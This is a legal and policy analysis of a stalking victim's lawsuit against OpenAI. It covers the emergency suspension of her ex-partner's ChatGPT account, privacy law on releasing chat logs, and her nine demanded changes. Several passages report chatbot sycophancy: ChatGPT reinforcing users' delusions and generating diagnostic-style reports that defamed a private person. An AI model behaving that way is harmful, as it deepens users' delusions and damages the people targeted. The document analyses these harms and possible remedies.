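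Kahn could have considered a narrower order that let the user keep ChatGPT but required OpenAI to stop it from writing about Doe. This would have let the user continue his work on breathing, but it would also have restricted speech by subject before any trial, which American courts are especially suspicious of. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction against repeating statements that a court had found defamatory at trial. No court has yet made such a finding about the reports on Doe. The user might also have evaded the narrower order by calling Doe "my ex" or giving her a false name. Suspending the account completely was cruder, but it treated all his subjects alike and was easier to enforce.

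### Why a judge's order differs from a company's choice

OpenAI could ban the user on its own. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Right to Terminate for Risk or Harm*, the company's terms let it end a person's access if his use could harm "OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", which plainly includes Doe. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so the user would have had no free-speech claim against OpenAI. A judge is part of the government, so a court order imposing the same ban raises a constitutional question.

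A government can't avoid that question by acting through a private company. Volokh cites *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to stop doing business with the group because it supported gun rights. The US Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. He also cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

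These cases show that Kahn's order needed a constitutional justification, but they don't settle whether it had one. The officials in *Vullo* and *Bantam Books* allegedly used threats to suppress ideas they disliked, and no judge had approved what they did. Kahn acted openly after hearing both parties, and nothing suggests that he was influenced by the user's opinions on sleep apnea. But the Supreme Court faulted the Rhode Island commission in part for listing books without first giving their publishers and distributors a hearing. Kahn's order has the same weakness, because the user who lost access wasn't at the hearing.

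### The missing user

Doe hasn't sued the user, so he had no lawyer in the courtroom. Before the ruling, Volokh pointed out in *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Doe's lawyers hadn't discussed the user's speech. OpenAI did, but the company also had its own interests to protect and was in no position to argue that he was harmless.

The Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Carroll v. Princess Anne* supports Volokh. Maryland officials had obtained a ten-day order against a white supremacist group's rallies without telling the group. The court held that such orders are invalid unless officials show that they couldn't notify the people concerned. The Maryland order bound the group directly, while Kahn's bound OpenAI, but both took away someone's means of speaking without giving them a chance to object.

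Volokh accepts that courts may restrict the speech of people in jail or in a mental health facility. He thinks an emergency order like this one might be justified, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. A court had found only that the ex-partner was seriously unwell, and it had since dismissed the charges. His arrest and commitment were good reasons to fear him, but they gave the court less power over him once he was free.

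The danger was also a good reason not to wait. If the judge had postponed everything until the user had a lawyer, Doe would have had to rely on OpenAI's promise in the meantime. A three-week suspension was a reasonable compromise, provided someone told the user about the May hearing and let him take part. The court could also have appointed a guardian to represent his interests, since he might not have been well enough to instruct a lawyer. Neither report of the hearing mentions such an arrangement.

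A restraining order against the user himself would have avoided much of this problem. California lets people seek a domestic violence restraining order against a former partner. A judge can grant temporary protection at once, and the accused person gets a hearing about three weeks later. The order can forbid all contact and harassment, including by voicemail, which suspending a ChatGPT account can't do. Doe had already obtained an Emergency Protective Order, but in California these last a week at most. According to the application, she was seeking another order and wanted the logs as evidence.

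### What her lawyers could learn from the logs

Doe said she wanted the chat logs to find out whether the user was planning to hurt her, so that she could decide on security and go to the police. She said her lawyers also needed them for the lawsuit, to find out whether ChatGPT invented the accusations against her and whether it helped with the threats.

The most recent conversations mattered most for Doe's safety. Her ex-partner had been in custody since January, so even these were three months old by April. They could reveal a plan he had made before his arrest, but not what he intended to do after his release. Her lawyers needed the older conversations for the lawsuit, especially those from the summer of 2025.

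It is unclear whether OpenAI still had all the chat logs. The company normally erases conversations within about 30 days after a user deletes them. But for much of the summer of 2025, a court order in a copyright case required it to keep deleted conversations, so some that the ex-partner had deleted may have survived.

Her lawyers had also asked for OpenAI's internal messages about the weapons flag and the restored account, and its records on her November report. Bloomberg Government mentions only the chat logs, so her lawyers may still not know who restored the account.

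### Does the Stored Communications Act cover ChatGPT?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts disclosure to private parties as well as to the government, according to EFF, a digital rights organisation. It applies to services that let people send and receive messages and to services that store or process data for the public. Courts have found that none of its exceptions covers an ordinary demand for evidence in a civil lawsuit. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI had a serious argument against giving Doe's lawyers the logs.

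Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a lecture published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that conversations with a chatbot count as electronic communications. When someone visits a website, their browser exchanges data with a computer, with no human at the other end, and courts have treated this as electronic communication for more than 20 years. Search queries have counted as the contents of a communication. A chatbot prompt is much like a search query, and the chatbot's reply is part of the exchange.

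Pfefferkorn also found that a federal agent had cited the Act when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT data, though she admits the agent may have copied the language from a template. Other lawyers agree with her main conclusion. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act probably prevents lawyers from using civil subpoenas to get chat contents from OpenAI. In Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

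The best counterargument comes from a murder case. Prosecutors accused Adrian Pina of killing his brother Samuel, and Pina wanted Samuel's social media messages from Snap and Meta. His lawyers hoped the messages would show that Samuel had a violent character, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not protect the messages, because both companies could access and use their customers' data for their own business purposes.

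Pfefferkorn shows that chats are communications, but the appeal court's test depends on what the company does with them. ChatGPT probably falls outside the Act under that test, because OpenAI trains its models on many customers' conversations unless they opt out, and it scans accounts for violations of its rules.

EFF has asked the California Supreme Court to reject this reasoning, arguing that people can reasonably expect privacy even if a provider has access to their messages. EFF has the better argument, because almost every email service scans messages for spam or viruses, and a law that stopped applying once a company looked at messages would protect very little. The court agreed to review the case in September 2024, which left the lower court's opinion without binding force. The parties had filed all their written arguments by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior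 Court*, but no decision appears to have followed.

Judge Corley's December finding on the Act in the Tumbler Ridge litigation is also unhelpful to OpenAI, though a better argument might succeed in another court.

### Who may receive what

If the Act does apply, the answer differs for each of Doe's requests:

| Information | Recipient | Would the Act allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user tried to log in | Doe | Probably, because this is account activity and not the contents of a conversation |
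| A threat he typed | The police | Yes, if OpenAI believes in good faith that an emergency endangers someone's life or physical safety |
| A threat he typed | The person threatened | Probably not without his consent |
| His complete chat logs | Doe's lawyers | Probably not without his consent |

The emergency exception lets a company give the contents of a conversation only to a government body. OpenAI could therefore legally have shown a threat against Doe to the police, but not to Doe herself. This is a strange result for a law meant to protect people, though the police can pass on a warning.

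OpenAI had no such excuse for refusing to tell Doe when her ex-partner tried to log in. These alerts would have been of limited use, because a failed login would not have shown that he was on his way to her home. But they would have cost almost nothing and might have warned her that he was trying to resume his old habits.

The police could also have obtained the logs with a search warrant, which avoids the problem with the Act. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the contents of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. OpenAI can find an account from very little information. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* describes a case in which investigators knew only two prompts and ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI apparently gave them a spreadsheet of data. Doe had given OpenAI the email address for her ex-partner's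 account. A warrant would have helped the police protect her, but her lawyers would not automatically have received the results.

The ex-partner's consent would have been the simplest way to get the chat logs released. California courts can order a person to consent to the release of his own messages, but only if he is before the court, and the lawsuit left him out.

### Protecting his privacy

The user told ChatGPT about his health, his breakup and his fears. Some of this concerns Doe, but much of it probably doesn't.

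OpenAI made a broader privacy argument in the New York copyright litigation and lost. News organisations and other plaintiffs wanted a sample of 20 million conversations to see how ChatGPT used their work. In November 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

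Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the orders to produce conversation logs, thought that people have a weaker privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to OpenAI than in secretly recorded phone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* describes the safeguards he relied on, including using a small sample of the billions of conversations and removing identifying details. A protective order also limited what the plaintiffs could do with the logs they received.

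Removing names wouldn't work in Doe's case because her lawyers know whose conversations they are reading, and a random sample could miss the conversation that matters. The court could still have limited the release to conversations that mention Doe, her family, violence or the weapons ban, and barred her lawyers from using them for anything except her safety and the lawsuit. In Pina's case, a judge was to examine the messages first, and that would have worked here too.

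Doe's lawyers could object that a search by name would miss conversations in which her ex-partner used a nickname or became convinced that people were watching him. The latter conversations matter because Doe alleges that GPT-4o deepened his delusions. The best solution would have been to release the conversations about Doe and any violence immediately, and decide about the rest after the May hearing. Bloomberg Government doesn't say whether Kahn imposed any limits, or whether Doe's lawyers could share the logs with her or the police.

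Eleven days after the order, OpenAI (2026) published its rules for civil requests for user data. It promises to notify users before disclosing anything "where legally possible and appropriate". It may also object if the party requesting the data could get it from their opponent in the lawsuit but hasn't tried hard enough. The rules mainly concern lawsuits between other people, but OpenAI is the defendant here. Notifying the user would still be sensible in this case. Ideally, a lawyer would tell him and explain what it meant, because an unexpected email saying Doe was about to read his conversations could make him angrier at her.

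Doe's ex-partner might also have had grounds to withhold some conversations. In June 2026, a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked a civil subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). If the ex-partner had used ChatGPT to prepare a defence against Doe's allegations, he could have made a similar argument in California, but only he would have known to raise it.

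### Telling other people named in the logs

Doe also wanted OpenAI to warn other potential victims if it had "any reason to believe" that the user threatened them. No public report names another potential victim. Whether negligence law requires such warnings is a separate question from whether a judge should order them in an emergency.

If the ex-partner's "Violence list" was a list of targets, there is a case for warning anyone else on it. Doe knew about the danger because he kept writing to her, but the others might have had no idea. Only OpenAI could have found out by reading the logs, and a short warning might have saved a life.

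But he had been writing about suffocations and a corrupt medical industry for months, so he probably named many doctors, researchers and officials without threatening them. "Any reason to believe" is such a low standard that OpenAI could have sent a warning to the wrong person with the same name, or frightened dozens of people, some of whom might have confronted him. Each warning would also have told a stranger something about his mental illness.

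Edelson PC argued that Doe was asking only for what OpenAI had already promised the Canadian government. This overstates OpenAI's letter, which promised better cooperation with the police but did not promise to warn potential victims or release private conversations to anyone's lawyer.

OpenAI should therefore have gone first to the police, who could have checked addresses, looked for weapons and decided whom to tell. It had all weekend before the hearing to read his recent conversations. A judge could have ordered that review without deciding in advance that everyone named in the logs should be warned.

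### The case since 13 April

No public report has confirmed that the hearing due on 6 May took place, and none has covered whether OpenAI delivered the logs by 17 April. By 5 December 2026, there were no reports of an amended complaint, a trial date or a demurrer (a defendant's argument that the allegations wouldn't support a legal claim even if true). The court had not set a trial date when Doe filed her declaration in April.

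The TRO lasted only until the May hearing, so it is unknown whether any court order still covers the user's account. OpenAI may have agreed to keep the account suspended, which would have made the hearing unnecessary and might explain why no outcome was reported. The judge may also have granted or refused the preliminary injunction without press coverage.

The lack of news about the logs matters more. If Doe's lawyers have had the logs since April, they may already know whether ChatGPT invented the accusations or the user dictated them, though a protective order could stop them from saying so in public. If OpenAI persuaded the court to delay the release, the lawyers may know no more than when they sued.

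The court could still add Doe's case to the group of ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco. Tech Observer reports that another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, tried to join the group by filing his case as related to it. Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI on 6 May, the day of Doe's scheduled hearing. He alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically and that OpenAI didn't respond to four messages about suicide. Doe similarly alleges that OpenAI failed to act on a warning.

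Most of the other cases are less similar. The lawyers who asked for the grouping discussed eight lawsuits in detail, five of which concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT harmed the plaintiffs or their relatives by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts.

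One judge could sensibly decide for all the lawsuits whether ChatGPT is a product and whether GPT-4o's flattery was a defect. But the restored account and the emergency order concern only Doe, and if she is still in danger, her lawyers have good reason to keep those two issues out of a large, slow proceeding.

They also promised to file a motion to let her continue under a pseudonym once OpenAI appeared in court, but no ruling has been reported. A federal judge in California recently allowed several women to stay anonymous in a suit against xAI over sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot, Grok, because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Doe has received death threats, so her fear is at least as reasonable. That doesn't answer Volokh's objection that the user already knows who she is.

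## The permanent changes Doe asks the court to order

Doe asks for money and for nine permanent changes to ChatGPT and the way OpenAI runs it. These changes would affect every user, whereas the emergency order of April 2026 covered one man's accounts for about three weeks.

### The money

Doe wants compensation for emotional distress, damage to her reputation and economic losses, plus punitive damages, interest and legal fees. The complaint gives no total, and California law bars plaintiffs from stating an amount for punitive damages in a complaint.

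Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. Doe's lawyers accuse OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for safety, which is part of California's definition of malice. But the definition also requires "despicable" conduct, and losing track of an email isn't despicable. Her claim would be much stronger if a manager had read her report, understood the danger and left the account open.

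The changes to ChatGPT could matter far more to OpenAI than punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If Doe received $200,000 in compensation, a punitive award of nine times that would be $1.8 million, which is about what OpenAI takes in as revenue every 20 minutes.

### The nine demands

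Edelson PC lists the demands at the end of the complaint. The table paraphrases them and adds an estimate of how easily a court could check whether OpenAI had obeyed.

| | Demand | Could a court check it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Stop providing unlicensed psychology or therapy | Hardly, because therapy has no clear boundary |
| (b) | Stop producing clinical or diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people | Yes, with test requests |
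| (c) | Prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions or targeting identifiable people | Partly, because experts disagree about replies |
| (d) | Prevent it from presenting a user's claims as authoritative psychological findings | Yes, with test requests |
| (e) | Disclose the risks of dependency, delusion reinforcement and misuse | Yes |
| (f) | Restrict, suspend or ban users whose behaviour is dangerous or escalating | Partly, because "dangerous" needs a definition |
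| (g) | Promptly escalate, review and act on credible reports of stalking and similar harm | Yes, if the order sets a deadline |
| (h) | Keep earlier flags on file and reverse them only after a documented review | Yes, from OpenAI's records |
| (i) | Accept independent monitoring and regular audits | Yes, though an audit can miss problems |

Surprisingly, the list doesn't include a permanent ban on the user, which Doe requested in November. In the introduction, her lawyers say the lawsuit should compel OpenAI to warn people its records identify as targets, but none of the nine demands requires that. OpenAI also wouldn't have to tell a victim what it had decided about her report. A judge could add these measures under the usual request for any other "just and proper" relief, but her lawyers would do better to ask for them directly.

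To win the permanent changes, Doe also needs evidence about current models. Courts normally grant a permanent injunction only if the wrong is likely to continue or happen again, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before she sued.

The wording also needs to be more specific, because an order has to make clear what the company must do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order didn't explain what that involved. Doe's demands for "meaningful" protocols and "safeguards" have the same weakness.

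### Limits on what ChatGPT writes

OpenAI could restrict ChatGPT's replies by training the model to decline certain requests, or by having a second model check each reply before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that classifies text by whatever policy it is given. A developer could write a similar policy for psychological reports. Using both methods would be safest, since the second model could catch some of the replies the first should have declined to write.

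#### Reports on real people

Demand (b) is the closest to what happened to Doe. Read literally, it would also stop a biographer from asking whether Abraham Lincoln's letters suggest depression, a journalist from summarising expert testimony about a defendant, and a psychologist from drafting notes on a patient. It might also stop a woman from asking whether her partner's behaviour is abusive.

A narrower rule would let ChatGPT discuss anyone's behaviour but not diagnose or score a private person, or write a formal report on them. OpenAI could make an exception for verified clinicians. The rule should also cover people the user doesn't name, because otherwise a harasser could add the name afterwards.

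To check compliance, an auditor could send ChatGPT 1,000 differently worded requests for such reports and count how many it produced. The auditor should also send harmless requests, such as the biographer's, to see how many it wrongly refused. The order would need a pass mark, because no language model refuses perfectly. If ChatGPT received 50,000 requests a week for such reports and OpenAI blocked 99 per cent of them, it would still produce 500 reports. Each could be a violation, because the complaint uses the word "prohibit".

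Demand (b) also raises a free speech problem because it would ban a whole type of document about anyone, including accurate ones. The injunction in *Balboa Island* covered only statements already found defamatory. A judge could more easily justify an order limited to false reports about Doe, but it would not protect anyone else.

Demand (d) is more modest. ChatGPT could still write up a user's grievance, but it would have to attribute it to the user and leave out invented scores, citation styles and claims of scientific rigour. This would inconvenience a social worker turning her case notes into a report, but she could add her professional conclusions herself. A harasser could also add conclusions, but he would have to invent the clinical language without ChatGPT's help.

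#### Delusions

Stopping ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions is much harder, because a delusion and an unusual but correct idea can look the same in a chat. Clinical trials have found that throat exercises can reduce sleep apnea in some patients, so ChatGPT shouldn't have dismissed the user's interest in breathing as madness. A crude filter would also interfere with religious discussion, fiction and conversations with genuine whistleblowers who think their employer is watching them.

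A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by checking the chatbot's replies instead of diagnosing the user. In 2025 Allan Brooks spent several weeks believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. In a sample of about 200 messages, more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement. A system that detected this could have switched Brooks to a more sceptical model without deciding whether he was ill.

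*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how OpenAI defines the harm, measures it, checks its policies with outside experts, retrains the model and measures again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent on psychosis-related prompts. It rose from 77 to 91 per cent on suicide and from 50 to 97 per cent on emotional dependence.

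The baseline for these figures was GPT-5 Instant, not GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of that model, which was ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's newest default model was therefore failing almost three-quarters of the psychosis-related tests in the month the company restored the user's account. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the model would have done better in ordinary conversations, but the weakness wasn't confined to the model Doe blames.

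An AI model graded those replies. Outside clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement, though from a different comparison. OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a judge couldn't fairly punish the company over one borderline reply. But she could order it to keep its failure rate below a set level on thousands of test conversations chosen by outside experts.

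#### Therapy

Demand (a) is the least workable of the nine. ChatGPT can't get a licence, so OpenAI would have to stop it from doing anything that counts as psychology. If that included calming someone during a panic attack, OpenAI's safest option would be to make ChatGPT refuse, which could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

When Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, its legislature defined the terms and exempted religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. A California judge would have to work out similar limits from a licensing law written for humans. The demand would also do little for Doe, because she was harmed by reports about her, not by therapy she received.

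### The account rules applied to 2025

The demands about accounts are easier to test against the facts. The table shows how they would have applied to the main events if OpenAI had followed them properly.

| Date | Event | Demand | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI bans the user and rejects his appeal | (f) | None, since OpenAI had already acted |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores his account | (h) | Someone records a reason, but may still restore it |
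| About 31 August | He sends OpenAI a link to his report on Doe | (f) | None unless staff open the link |
| 14 November | OpenAI answers Doe's report | (g), (h) | A reviewer finds the August ban and the linked report, and probably suspends him |
| 31 December | He sends the encoded message | (f), (g) | He has no account to encode it with, but can still send it |

Demand (h) might not have changed the result in August. If the weapons flag was a false alarm, a reviewer could have recorded that and restored the account while fully complying with the demand. The rule would have made a difference if nobody had read the account, or if a careful reviewer had come across the reports on Doe while checking it.

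OpenAI could also satisfy the rule with one sentence covering thousands of accounts. To prevent that, the order should require a separate note for each account, listing the conversations the reviewer opened.

The complaint words its demand about earlier flags in two ways. The section on unfair competition would require OpenAI to "preserve and act on" them. The final list would bar OpenAI from disregarding or reversing them without a documented reason. The final version is better because most flags for very rare dangers are false, and OpenAI shouldn't have to punish people over false ones.

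The rules would have helped most in November, through two steps that require no new technology. Under demand (g), customer support would have passed Doe's email to someone with the authority to suspend the account, and under demand (h), that person would have seen the August ban.

"Prompt" still needs to be defined as a specific deadline. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Under the same deadline, OpenAI would have had to decide on Doe's report by 15 November, the day of the first voicemail her lawyers cite after it. That might have been too late to affect the voicemail, but it was more than six weeks before the threat about her legs. A suspension would not have stopped him from phoning her, though.

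OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone the user has chosen if the user may be at risk of self-harm, and the company aims to review these cases within one hour, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact for ChatGPT to alert a designated person*. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A deadline would achieve little unless OpenAI hired enough reviewers to meet it.

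An auditor could easily check compliance by picking 200 stalking reports at random and looking up when each arrived, who read it, whether that person found earlier flags and what they decided.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has made several changes without a court order. Its *GPT-5.1 System Card*, from November 2025, added tests for delusions, psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its pre-release checks. This makes OpenAI less likely to release another model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o without noticing the problem, although the company still decides what counts as a pass.

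In May 2026 it introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about worrying things a user has said in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives these results for difficult test cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
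|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These are improvements in how often ChatGPT replied safely, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 16 per cent could mean going from 50 safe replies in 100 to 58, or from 80 to about 93. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. A wrong note about violence could make ChatGPT treat an innocent person with suspicion.

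Safety summaries might have helped with the conversation titled "Violence list expansion", depending on what was in it. They probably wouldn't have stopped the known reports about Doe, because OpenAI designed them for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not for attacks on someone's character.

Trusted Contact would have been even less useful. The user has to choose the contact himself, and this user had already rejected Doe's advice to get help.

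The latest results, published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), include tests on conversations in which someone's intent to commit violence or self-harm is clear from the whole exchange but not from any single message. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. It also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. This weakens the argument that stricter safeguards must make ChatGPT less useful, though the same result can't be assumed for psychological reports without testing.

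None of these announcements includes a limit on scored reports about private people. OpenAI has focused on users in distress and on violence, so demand (b) would add something new.

### What California law now requires

Two state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 cover small parts of what Doe wants.

SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, since many people use it for companionship, but OpenAI could argue that it is a general tool.

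A company covered by SB 243 must:

- tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, including how often it referred users to crisis services.

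The law lets anyone injured by a violation, including people who aren't users, sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But Doe would have to connect her injury to one of the duties in the law, and those don't include preventing delusions or answering reports from stalking victims. A missed crisis referral might support a claim by the family of a user who died by suicide, but it had little to do with the reports sent to Doe's colleagues.

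AB 489, the law on implied healthcare licences, is closer to demand (d) because it expressly covers "reports" and "assessments" as well as advice. It prohibits wording in an AI product or its advertising that implies a licensed human is providing the advice, report or assessment. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards can enforce the law.

OpenAI could comply with AB 489 and still produce every known report on Doe, since they aren't labelled as the work of a licensed professional. The legislature could also ban AI-generated psychological scores for people who haven't agreed to an assessment. That would be clearer than asking a judge to derive the same rule from the Unfair Competition Law.

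### Warnings and outside monitoring

OpenAI could quickly carry out demand (e) by adding a notice to ChatGPT. The constitutional risk is modest if the notice is factual. A federal appeals court upheld a Berkeley rule requiring shops to give phone buyers information about radio-wave exposure. A notice that "ChatGPT may agree with you when you are wrong" would be easy to defend, but one stating that ChatGPT causes psychological dependency would lead to a dispute about the evidence. The notice would probably have done little for this user, for the same reasons that weaken Doe's failure-to-warn claims.

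Independent monitoring could achieve more, because OpenAI does most of the measuring itself. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that promised guardrails weren't working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report can't replace outside tests, because OpenAI can choose what to leave out of it.

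Courts and regulators have imposed monitoring on technology companies before. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement created a committee of three technical experts with access to its source code, and court oversight lasted until 2011. A judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, and she appointed a monitor for two years. Apple fought the monitor over his fees and access to executives.

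An audit can miss a serious failure, as one did at Facebook. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission order required the company to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had learned during the period under review that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. An auditor who checks only whether written procedures exist could likewise approve OpenAI's reporting system without noticing that nobody answers the emails.

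Doe's lawyers don't say who would choose the monitor, how long the appointment would last or what the monitor could read. The monitor would need OpenAI's enforcement records and permission to test its models, but should rarely need to read conversations that identify users. A protective order should cover any that the monitor does read.

The Microsoft, Apple and Facebook cases all involved the government, while Doe is one private plaintiff. California judges sometimes decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would make them act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court agreed that a trial judge shouldn't supervise staffing levels at nursing homes, which was the state health department's job. OpenAI could similarly argue that a judge shouldn't supervise a chatbot, although California has no agency that already does this.

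State attorneys general may be better placed to get such changes. In August 2026 Meta settled claims about harm to teenagers with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and Washington, D.C. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps but admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists changes including daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night and muted notifications during school hours. Anyone with a test account can check whether these work, but a promise not to validate delusions is much harder to check.

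Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these cases with the claims against Meta. Florida's attorney general has gone further than Doe by asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. Private plaintiffs such as Michael Lines also want court-ordered safeguards, as the complaint from Tech Justice Law shows.

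If several of these cases succeed, OpenAI could face conflicting orders. One court might order it to make ChatGPT end conversations with people who seem deluded, while another might require ChatGPT to continue them and direct those people to help. Rules for handling victims' reports are much less likely to conflict, since a company that must answer within 48 hours in one state can do the same everywhere. Doe's lawyers could therefore offer to settle for demands (g) and (h), with a deadline and an outside auditor, and leave the disputed limits on ChatGPT's replies to legislators.
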